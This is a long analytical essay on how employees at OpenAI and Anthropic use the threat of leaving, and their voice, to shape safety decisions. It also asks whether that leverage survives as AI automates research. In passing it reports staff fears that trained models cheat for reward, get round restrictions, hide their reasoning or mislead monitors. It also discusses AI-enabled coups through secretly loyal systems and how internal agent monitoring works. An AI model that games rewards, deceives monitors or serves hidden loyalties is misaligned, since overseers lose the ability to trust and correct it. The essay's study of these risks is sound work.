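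Suppose an outsider starts out thinking that a researcher who quits with a warning like this is equally likely to be sincere or seeking attention, and that 60% of sincere people would leave before the vesting date but only 10% of attention seekers would (these figures are invented). After he leaves early, the outsider should raise the chance that he is sincere from 50% to about 86%, which is 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.1).

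Giving up money is evidence that Coxon was sincere, but it doesn't show that he was right. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared that it would have to cut corners if the race continued. A forecast like that is harder to check than a report of a skipped test. His sacrifice was also smaller than it could have been, because he still owned equity in OpenAI and had worked at Anthropic only briefly. And for someone who does want attention, 115 million views might be worth more than $160,000.

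Colleagues at Anthropic backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote that Coxon was correct that people at the company believed AI could kill everyone. Hubinger put the chance at more than 10% within a decade and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried. Both knew more than a newcomer of four months. They also still worked at Anthropic, which was preparing to go public, so they were risking their jobs and perhaps the value of their shares.

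Their support made it harder to dismiss Coxon as a lone malcontent. One Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat quoted by The Irish Times that Coxon had only made public "what we've all been saying". His exit also led others to speak out. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind then posted warnings of their own, and Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced a Coalition of Concerned AI Staff to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. She suggested that people thinking of leaving should also ask what leverage they would have if they stayed.

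Coxon urged other researchers to call for different conditions, which isn't a request that a company can grant or refuse. Six of the dozen employees who spoke to the New York Times said some staff were more specific and pressed top executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed. None of the six is named, so readers can't tell how senior they were or how many colleagues joined them.

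The executives shifted their position, at least in what they said. That week, Altman told staff at an OpenAI meeting that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. On Saturday, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis soon backed him.

The timing suggests that Coxon had some influence, but Amodei gave other reasons. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that he had been convinced over the previous few months by the speed at which AI was now helping to build better AI, and by the Hugging Face attack. The first had already led Anthropic to call for a pause mechanism in June. Alberto adds that Anthropic and OpenAI were so far ahead by September that a slowdown would hurt them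 less, and notes that some people read the essay as marketing before the stock market listing.

Coxon's resignation probably had more effect on when Amodei spoke and how many people listened than on what he thought. The essay led to a commitment from Amodei to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, and the company made an agreement with METR the next month. But neither Coxon nor the staff who wanted a pause had made outside evaluation their main demand, and neither company stopped developing new models.

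### OpenAI's politics and Greg Brockman's donation

OpenAI's position on regulation also changed in 2026. Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped move the company from resisting regulation and the candidates who supported it to working with state lawmakers. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an independent auditing bill in California.

The evidence for staff influence is thin here because it comes from the people who claim to have had it, and there is no public letter to compare with what OpenAI did. A spokesperson agreed that there was a lot of internal debate but said the company's positions depended on how quickly its technology was advancing. Sources close to the developers gave Curi a more political explanation, that executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it.

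A source close to the Trump administration complained to Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI in policy matters. The remark is some evidence that the researchers had influence, since the source had no reason to flatter them. But someone who wants less regulation might also find it convenient to blame staff for a choice that executives made for commercial reasons.

The case of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is better documented. He and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict rules on AI, and pledged another $25 million for 2026. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*, which relays a WIRED report, the couple also gave $25 million to a group supporting Trump, and by February some OpenAI employees were uncomfortable with the scale of their political giving. Brockman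 acknowledged the disagreement but didn't change his plans at the time.

Employees later warned Brockman on Slack, OpenAI's internal chat service, that the donations were harming the company's reputation and could drive talented people to Anthropic. Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك"* (2026) describes the messages, which the news site Semafor had obtained. At the end of September, Brockman dropped the second donation. He told staff in an internal message that the group kept reflecting on OpenAI and had become "so much of a distraction for people here". Truthout's *Reject AI Billionaire Cash, Progressive Caucus Leader Casar Tells Democrats* quotes the message from the New York Times.

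This fits the exit-voice game well. Staff warned that people would leave for a particular rival, and Brockman gave their distraction as a reason for stopping in his message. A protest can succeed easily when the company has little to lose by giving way, and here the donation was Brockman's personal money, so dropping it took nothing out of OpenAI's budget and delayed none of its products.

Other people had been pressuring him too. Some ChatGPT users had joined a campaign called QuitGPT over his support for Trump. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said progressives had worked hard to make the political group toxic, and that the cancelled donation showed the pressure was working. Public anger could also have influenced him through the staff, if they were upset because they had to explain the donations to their friends.

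The concession was limited. Brockman announced only about five weeks before the midterm elections that he and his wife had no plans to give more "at this time". The group kept the first $25 million. In late October it was spending millions of dollars to influence at least 48 congressional races, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers the day after the news of Brockman's decision, so the decision is not evidence that management had become tolerant of dissent in general.

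Amodei says competition for staff can influence a company even when nobody resigns. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. thezvi quotes this in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and mostly likes it, but suspects that some candidates name a practice to look like a good fit for Anthropic. Its rivals may then overestimate how much recruits care, but they would still have a reason to adopt the practice for as long as they believed recruits cared that much.

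### The November dissent and Anthropic's delay

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic were alarmed by models their companies had not yet released. According to Daily Sabah, some wanted to keep the most capable models for internal use, and others thought the companies should stop training new ones.

They had two main technical worries. The first was that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, may teach a capable model to earn the reward by cheating or getting round its restrictions. The second was that some advanced models hid their reasoning or gave false explanations that satisfied the people monitoring them. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models* reports that several employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety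 and had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* points out that the employees are unnamed. Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story but less than half a percent of Anthropic's workforce alone, and people who talk to reporters are probably more worried than their colleagues. It isn't clear how many wanted training stopped or whether any of them could have stopped it. The report also doesn't name anyone at either company who disagreed with them.

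Six days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, from November until at least January. Anthropic had already mentioned the delay in its comments to Axios for the 24 November story, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. So although the delay looked like a partial concession to staff demands for a halt, publication of the story can't have caused it. The same employees may have been arguing for a delay in private for months, though.

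Amodei said he wanted to hold the company "to a higher standard of safety", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. He said the decision was not a response to a security incident or to a credible concern that one had happened. Anthropic had already assigned dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring, and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders, according to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

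If Amodei's account is right, no single incident caused the delay, unlike OpenAI's in September. But he had written in his September essay that the summer's incidents had changed what he thought was safe. A few weeks before the announcement, METR had also found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Regulation may also have played a part, since Democrats were about to take control of Congress and Amodei had set out the laws he wanted in the same essay. Anthropic would be more persuasive in asking for mandatory limits if it had already accepted some.

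The delay may also have hurt Anthropic less than it seemed to. Amodei called six weeks substantial, because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic had completed its share sale eleven days earlier, and its share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Other news may have moved the price, but investors did not punish the company for waiting.

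Staff who wanted training to stop did not get what they asked for. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. He rejected stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. This is a fair objection, since several of that year's worst incidents involved models that had never left a developer's own systems. OpenAI said only that its new safety requirements could slow its releases.

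The Anthropic staff who wanted more caution got a delay in model training and a small restriction on how the company uses its own models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research that would make future models more capable. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, described the waiting period as an experiment, so the company could easily drop it.

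It will be clearer in January whether any of this lasts. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety by then. If Anthropic starts training on schedule while its safety staff say the work isn't finished, that will be better evidence of how much influence they have than anything that happened in November.

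## Can staff power weaken a developer's safety commitments?

Most of the staff campaigns of 2026 asked developers to be more careful. But in the most powerful staff revolt so far, at OpenAI in November 2023, almost everyone at the company threatened to leave unless the board reinstated the chief executive it had just fired. The board, whose job was to put OpenAI's mission before profit, gave way within five days.

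### OpenAI in November 2023

At the time, a non-profit controlled OpenAI's business, and its directors had no duty to make money for investors. Lawfare describes this board as the guarantor of OpenAI's promise to build AI that benefits all of humanity. On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors removed the other two, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, from the board and fired Altman as chief executive. According to Fan and Nguyen, they said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo.

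Sutskever had wanted Altman gone for at least a year. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* records his 2025 testimony that he waited until most of the directors were no longer obviously friendly with Altman. He then sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

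In *Former OpenAI board member explains why they fired Sam Altman*, Lawler reports Toner's account that the board learned about ChatGPT from Twitter and that Altman several times gave it wrong information about safety processes. In one example from *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, Altman told the directors that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, and Toner later found that it had approved only one.

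The directors explained almost none of this to the staff. Brockman and senior researchers including Jakub Pachocki quit, according to SemiAnalysis. On Sunday, Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest backer, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reports that by the end of Monday, 747 of the 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave. Sutskever was among those who signed. The other three directors were at first willing to test the threat, but late on Tuesday they agreed to Altman's return. Three of the four directors who had fired him left the board.

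### Why the threat worked

Microsoft offered every OpenAI employee a job with the same boss and most of the same colleagues. It also supplied OpenAI's computing power, so the work could have resumed fairly quickly. Other companies were also recruiting, and the head of Salesforce offered to match OpenAI researchers' pay.

OpenAI could have replaced twenty engineers, but not all 747 people who signed. The number of signatures also made leaving less risky for each person, because a company that had lost most of its staff would not have been worth staying at.

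Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back. They were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and his firing put the sale in doubt, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's $86 billion share sale in jeopardy after Altman firing* (2023). Suppose an employee expected $2 million for her shares with Altman in charge and $500,000 without him (both figures are invented). She would gain $1.5 million from his return. If he stayed away, leaving would cost her only $500,000, which Microsoft could easily make up. *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*, by Heeter and Clark, reports that the sale was back on track after his return and that investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of shares, possibly more.

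Some staff were bluffing. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) reports that many didn't want to work at Microsoft, which they thought was bureaucratic, and expected to lose money by moving. But the directors couldn't tell how many would really leave. If losing nearly everyone was ten times as bad for the board as taking Altman back, the exit-voice game implies that even a 10% chance of a mass exit was enough reason to reinstate him.

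A board that cares only about its mission should be harder to threaten. When executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission, Toner replied, according to Sutskever, that the company's destruction would be consistent with it. Her answer makes sense if OpenAI's collapse would have slowed dangerous work. But Microsoft was offering to pay the same people to continue the same work under directors who answered to shareholders. If OpenAI's board had held out, it would have lost control of the work without stopping it.

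The directors had the legal power to fire the chief executive. To use it, they also needed employees who would work for his successor.

### What the staff and the directors say

In their letter, the staff called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" (InformationWeek, *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*). They also complained that the board had replaced Murati, its first choice as interim chief executive, within two days. Murati wanted Altman back, even though she had supplied much of the evidence against him. She testified that the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board's process could not be trusted (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). Sutskever says he signed the letter to keep OpenAI from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself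 as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, also signed the letter. She told a jury in 2026 that she had feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. So the letter doesn't show that 97% of the staff wanted less caution.

Toner thinks employees heard of only two possible outcomes, Altman's return or the end of the company. She also says many were afraid to oppose him because they had seen him retaliate against others. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that McCauley testified that directors had heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Wccftech reports that some employees have since said they felt pressure to sign, which gives Toner's account some support.

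Bret Taylor, who became chair of the new board, replied to Toner that an outside law firm had reviewed the firing. The firm concluded that concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development had not prompted it. This doesn't quite answer her complaint, because even if every product turns out to be safe, directors can't enforce a safety promise if the chief executive misinforms them about safety reviews.

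The directors' case had weaknesses too. Sutskever admitted that he had not spoken to several of the people named in his memo. He also did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety review that the memo discussed. He called the process rushed and the board inexperienced. The staff may have been right to doubt the directors' competence, but forcing them out also showed any future board what could happen if it fired Altman.

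Much of this testimony comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The jury sided with OpenAI in 2026, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), but it was deciding Musk's claims, not whether the directors were right to fire Altman.

### Why staff may resist a pause

*Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a blog post, predicts that if a developer suddenly paused its most advanced work, its staff might revolt on the scale of the one at OpenAI in November 2023. The pause would most affect the researchers who make models more capable. They tend to have high status and long-standing connections, so they could rally others. They could also take what they know to a rival that hadn't paused. An employer that expects this has a strong reason never to pause. If it pauses anyway and they leave, their work may help the rival reach a dangerous stage of development sooner.

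Equity makes the problem worse. The employee in the earlier example has $1.92 million in vested and unvested shares after three years. If a long pause cut the share price by 30%, she would lose $576,000 on paper, almost five times her expected loss from speaking up. Real holdings can be much larger. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee, acknowledged at the trial that his stake was worth more than $10 million, according to The American Bazaar (2026). ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reports that Sutskever, who left in 2024, put his own at about $7 billion. Not everyone acts out of financial interest, and Sutskever testified that he had not been worried about losing his equity in 2023.

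The post suggests warning staff early, planning new roles for them, and offering unhappy employees paid leave. Commenters add that developers should pay staff more in cash and less in shares, and give each employee a "pause role", a safety project to join if the company stops its usual work. One commenter objects that the company would spend its savings on idle researchers while rivals caught up.

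By its own account, the post is based on almost no knowledge of how developers govern themselves, and the pauses of 2026 were calmer than it predicts. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have faced a staff revolt over its training delays. But the delays were short, many employees wanted them, and Anthropic's share price rose when it announced its own. A year-long pause that halved the share price would be a much harder test.

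### When cautious staff leave

An AI developer's most cautious staff may be the first to leave, like the parents in Hirschman's failing school who care most about quality. Suppose 100 of a developer's 1,000 employees would object strongly to a skipped safety test. Sixty of them leave, and the company replaces them with typical recruits, of whom one in ten would object. The company now has only 46 objectors, so it has become less cautious even though nobody has changed their mind.

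OpenAI lost many safety staff in 2024, though not all of them left in protest. That year it dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping advanced AI under human control, and Campbell's AGI Readiness team, which studied how to prepare for such AI. OpenAI let the members look for other jobs in the company. Campbell found none that would let her do the work she wanted, and about half her team left. The company's priorities changed before these staff left, but their departure also removed some of the people most likely to argue for reversing the change.

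### Stay or leave?

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research has argued that a few safety staff can be useful even in a careless company. He imagines a developer in a hurry, where only ten employees take seriously the danger that its models might work against it. They have little political influence, so they need to make it easier for the company to let them work than to fire them. Their safety measures must take few resources and give their colleagues almost no extra trouble. They could do things such as build safeguards that make a model less likely to escape, gather evidence of danger to persuade people outside, or do research that makes later models more trustworthy.

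This fits the exit-voice game. If losing all ten staff would lower the company's payoff by 0.1, they can't win back six weeks of testing by threatening to leave, because the testing would lower it by 1, but they might well win a monitoring program that lowers it by 0.05.

Critics doubt that many such measures exist, because almost anything useful makes somebody's work harder. They also expect that a careless company would give the ten very little computing power and might stop them from publishing alarming results. The warning before the Hugging Face attack supports both sides. The two OpenAI employees wanted better monitoring, which would probably have helped. A small group could have run it, but the executives turned them down.

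The opposite view is that safety staff who stay lend a reckless company their skill and good name. A technique they invent to make a model safer may also make it more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began partly as safety research and then helped make chatbots popular. A company can also point to its safety team when it recruits or lobbies. If respected researchers refused to work there, talented people might feel less comfortable joining.

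Those who favour staying reply that researchers who quit one at a time hardly slow a rich company, because it can hire replacements who worry less. They also think safety research can't be separated from work on capable models, so anyone who avoids that work will contribute little to safety research.

Whether a employee who disagrees should stay depends largely on what they can do inside the company and what they can do outside it. Daniel Kokotajlo's exit helped end OpenAI's non-disparagement terms because he refused to sign them. A researcher who leaves quietly gives up her influence inside without telling the public anything. Someone who runs the only system that monitors a company's models should probably stay as long as the company lets that system work. The argument for staying is weaker at a developer with a large safety team, where a colleague would take over.

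### Anthropic as a group exit

Cautious staff who leave together can start their own company. Seven former OpenAI leaders founded Anthropic in 2021. Before they left, there was a struggle inside OpenAI. Sutskever wrote in his memo that Dario Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and that Altman had neither agreed nor refused. Sutskever said he did not know the exact conditions but thought they were unfair. His account doesn't establish why the group left.

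The founding of Anthropic had mixed effects on safety. It gave worried OpenAI researchers another place to work, which raised their exit value (E) and later gave weight to the staff's warning about Brockman's donations. But OpenAI lost several leaders at once, and another company joined the race to build powerful AI. A strong rival also raises each developer's gain from overriding cautious staff (B). It's hard to say which effect was larger because we can't observe what would have happened without Anthropic.

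According to Sutskever, OpenAI's directors discussed a merger during the weekend after Altman's firing in November 2023 that would have brought Anthropic's leaders back to run OpenAI. Marketing AI Institute reports that he recalls Toner being the most supportive, though she disputes his account. The talks soon ended because of practical obstacles.

### Who gave the researchers a mandate?

Even when staff push for caution, people might question why they should decide. The most influential are a small group of very well-paid scientists whom the public did not elect and cannot remove. Curi suggests that any deal a developer makes with the government or with its rivals now also has to satisfy its top researchers.

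Officials in Washington complained in 2026 that AI companies were inconsistent, opposing a proposal and later supporting it. One source, who said that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, also said the company was no longer a leader in driving policy. The officials have a fair practical complaint, because a lawmaker can't easily negotiate with an executive whose staff may undo the deal. But a White House official called OpenAI an incredible partner and pointed to the safety accord it had just signed with the president.

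Executives have no public mandate either. Investors or directors chose them, and at Anthropic the founders hold a majority of the general votes. Executives have legal duties that ordinary researchers don't, and a board can in principle dismiss them, but after November 2023 it would be hard to claim that OpenAI's chief executive was more accountable than its staff.

The objection is weaker when staff ask a company to keep a promise it has already made to the public. Employees who insist on the six weeks of testing in a published framework aren't imposing their own policy. Those who want the company to back a particular bill, or to refuse lawful work for an elected government, need a better argument than that they are hard to replace. Staff who demand that a company break its safety promise have the weakest claim, however many of them there are.

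### When staff power protects a promise

Staff power pushes a company towards what its most needed employees want, if they want it enough to leave. Suppose a company's safety framework requires a pause that would cost it 1 unit in lost sales, and each hard-to-replace researcher who leaves costs it 0.1 units. Thirty of these researchers would leave if the company refused to pause, and forty would leave for a rival if it paused. Refusing would therefore cost 3 units and pausing would cost 5, so the company would lose less by breaking its safety commitment.

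| | Cost of pausing | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals keep going, staff hold mostly shares | 1 + 4 = 5 | 3 |
| Company protects staff pay, so only ten leave over the pause | 1 + 1 = 2 | 3 |
| Rivals pause too, so nobody leaves over the pause | 1 | 3 |

In the first case the company breaks its promise, even though thirty of its best researchers are ready to resign over it. In the other two it keeps the promise because of those thirty, since without them it would lose nothing by refusing to pause. The cautious researchers are equally determined in all three cases. The cases differ in how much their colleagues lose by a pause and whether a rival will let those colleagues carry on their work.

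Staff also need to know why someone has invoked the promise. OpenAI's directors asked 770 people to accept a decision that threatened their savings and their work, and gave them one sentence of explanation. A safety committee that orders a halt will need to show staff enough evidence to persuade them, or at least let colleagues they trust examine it. If most staff think the halt is arbitrary and another company offers to hire them all, the committee may have to back down, as the directors did.

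## Will staff keep their leverage as AI does more of the research?

OpenAI's staff got their way in November 2023 because the company could not run without them. Developers are now building AI systems that do more of their research, and a threat to resign gives staff less leverage if software can do their work. In the exit-voice game, this lowers L, the company's loss when someone leaves.

### When does the company stop listening?

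The researcher who objects to cutting a model's testing from six weeks to one still has an exit value of 0.3 and a cost of voice of 0.2. At first the company would lose 1.5 if she left. Suppose this loss shrinks in proportion to the share of her work that AI can do.

| Share of her work AI can do | L (company's payoff from giving way) | Company's payoff from ignoring her | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
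| 0% | 1.5 | 1 | She speaks and management restores the testing |
| 30% | 1.05 | 1 | She speaks and management restores the testing |
| 40% | 0.9 | 1 | She leaves quietly |
| 60% | 0.6 | 1 | She leaves quietly |

She loses her influence over the testing once AI can do a third of her work, even though the company would still be worse off if she left. In a real company nobody knows L exactly, so she might learn that she has lost this influence only when management turns her down.

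She can still win cheaper concessions. Until AI can do two-thirds of her work, for example, she can win a monitoring programme that costs the company 0.5. Staff would therefore first lose their influence over the decisions that cost the company most, such as delaying a release.

Acting together also helps less. If each engineer has an L of 0.1, eleven of them can outweigh the company's gain of 1 from ignoring them. Once AI can do 60% of their work, it would take 26 engineers. A research strike like the one some DeepMind staff have discussed would be weaker if AI agents kept improving Gemini during it, although someone would have to direct the agents.

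Faster research can reduce staff's leverage even if AI can't replace any of them. Suppose AI doubles the pace at every developer. A six-week delay then puts a company as far behind as a twelve-week delay did before. If this raises the company's gain from ignoring the researcher (B) from 1 to 2, it will let her go even though L is still 1.5. Her exit value may also fall if rivals are hiring fewer people.

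### How much of the research does AI do?

*When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned that evidence on this question depended almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by the companies. The companies have since published more, but each chooses its own measures and does most of the measuring itself.

In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude, its AI system, does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which comes from the research group Epoch AI and runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In August, 26% of the work was at AL4, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 (AI does large parts of a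 task under close human direction) or above, and none was at AL5.

A person still supervises the work that AI "leads". The index doesn't show how many tasks one person can supervise, which matters more for L. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, nearly six for every employee the company had at the end of September.

Anthropic also told investors that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to its code in September. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the company didn't define a contribution, or say how much of the code went into use without human changes. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that Anthropic's internal use of Claude has been worth more than its spending on staff every month since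 April. But that comparison values Claude at customer prices and leaves out shares, which are a large part of staff pay.

OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern". Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly notes that this shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Over the previous six months, people had intervened in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded.

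The best outside evidence comes from METR, which spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that scores on Anthropic's index of model capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR thought most of the speed-up came from AI, which staff still used mainly as an assistant. It also saw signs that AI would soon make more contributions entirely on its own.

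As of September, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI. METR's central estimate is not far below a doubling, and the uncertainty is large enough to include one. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, so on the simplest reading AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. METR also warned that its index measures tasks that are easy to check and might exaggerate real progress.

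The two organisations disagree more about what the evidence means for Anthropic's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

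Outsiders can't check this themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the evidence was commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean that even the outside estimate depends on what Anthropic lets people see.

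None of these figures measures L directly. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking how researchers spend their time and what share of research spending goes to capital, such as computing power, rather than labour. Both measures would help, but a rising capital share could mean either that AI is replacing researchers or that each researcher is directing more computers. What a company will pay to keep someone is probably a better guide to how much it needs them.

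### Who becomes harder to replace?

Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model told METR they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That is hard to reconcile with a company moving 1.9 times as fast. People may overestimate how much AI helps them. When Anthropic staff reported a fourfold productivity gain earlier in the year, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gave a best guess of about 1.55 times, with low confidence.

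Bottlenecks could also explain part of the gap. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast but can't help with the other half. The faster half shrinks from 50 days to about four, so the whole project takes about 54 days and runs only 1.85 times as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law, the principle that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole.

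The work that hasn't changed used to take half of the time and now takes 92%. Someone who does that work well has become much more valuable to the company, but a colleague whose job was in the other half may now be easy to replace.

At Anthropic, reviewing code that Claude wrote has become a bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. At OpenAI, high-level planning accounts for very little of what agents write. People there still choose research priorities, judge results and decide whether to deploy a model. Automation could give more leverage to the people who make these decisions and to the few with critical access, such as those who can start a large training run.

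The Decoder reports that Anthropic has described a future in which 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more. In such a company, an employee who previously had an L of 0.1 might have one as high as 10, unless a colleague or an AI system could take over their work. But the other 9,900 people would have no leverage, and executives could more easily fill 100 jobs than 10,000 with people who agree with them.

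Being a bottleneck gives staff leverage only if the company has to wait for them. A developer can't train a model until someone has decided what to train, but it can release one before an overworked safety reviewer has finished. Safety staff may therefore lose leverage sooner than the researchers who make models more capable, even if AI is no better at safety work than at capabilities research. They might keep some protection if those researchers insist on having a good safety team.

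Human judgement may not remain a bottleneck for long. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress, although Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. According to McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, but that development could speed up further.

For now, top researchers are scarce and powerful. In October 2026, Curi described some of them as nearly as influential in the safety debate as Altman or Amodei. Anthropic's workforce grew more than fivefold in the 21 months to September 2026, so AI had not reduced its overall need for people. But its quarterly revenue grew 86-fold between the last quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2026, so revenue per employee rose roughly fifteenfold. This could mean that a typical employee is more valuable, or that most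 of the growth no longer depends on any particular employee.

### Fewer people who can refuse

Even an employee with no leverage can refuse an order or report it. A junior tester whom the company could easily replace can still tell the Attorney General what she saw. If AI does her job, there may be no employee who sees the same things and can report them.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the most dramatic version of this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Someone who wants to seize power normally needs soldiers and officials to carry out orders, and a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. AI that could do their jobs would remove this obstacle. The three authors worry especially about AI systems that are loyal to one leader, openly or in secret, and about a few people having sole access to the most powerful systems. The head of an AI developer, or a small group inside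 one, might be well placed to get both.

Staff can also lose leverage over smaller abuses. Suppose hiding a failed safety test needs 20 people to cooperate, and each has a 5% chance of refusing or reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is about 64%. If AI does most of the work and the cover-up needs only two people, that chance falls to about 10%.

AI systems might refuse orders too. Davidson and his colleagues want developers to train them not to help with coups and to check them for hidden loyalties. But a thousand copies of one model are likely to respond similarly to the same order, so they don't provide a thousand independent chances of a refusal. The company also trains the model, so executives planning wrongdoing could try to make it more obedient first.

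Monitoring may catch some of what human colleagues would have noticed. Anthropic says an automated monitor checks every agent action on its main internal platform before the agent carries it out, and a second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of the most serious cases reach a person each week, according to Mint. The people who read those cases may be few, and they could become the company's most important potential whistleblowers.

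Automation could also reduce everyday contact among colleagues. At OpenAI, several teams that held office hours for researchers with technical problems saw fewer visitors in 2026, and one stopped holding them. This saves everyone time, but staff who talk to each other less may be slower to discover that they share a worry.

### Rights that don't depend on scarcity

A legal right can protect someone the company doesn't need. SB 53 gives a covered employee the same protection from retaliation whether she is the world's best researcher or one of a hundred people who could do her job. In the game, a penalty for ignoring her can make up for a low L, but it must grow as L falls and exceed 1 if the company would lose nothing when she left.

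Automation can make whistleblower protections harder to use. If a company fires a researcher after she reports a danger, SB 53 requires it to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. A company that has just automated most of her team can make that case more convincingly than one that cites poor collaboration. The law also protects fewer people if AI takes over the jobs of assessing and managing catastrophic risks. Automation could also reduce the number of employees with a vote. Anthropic issues its Class E shares to employees, so fewer people would hold them if its workforce shrank.

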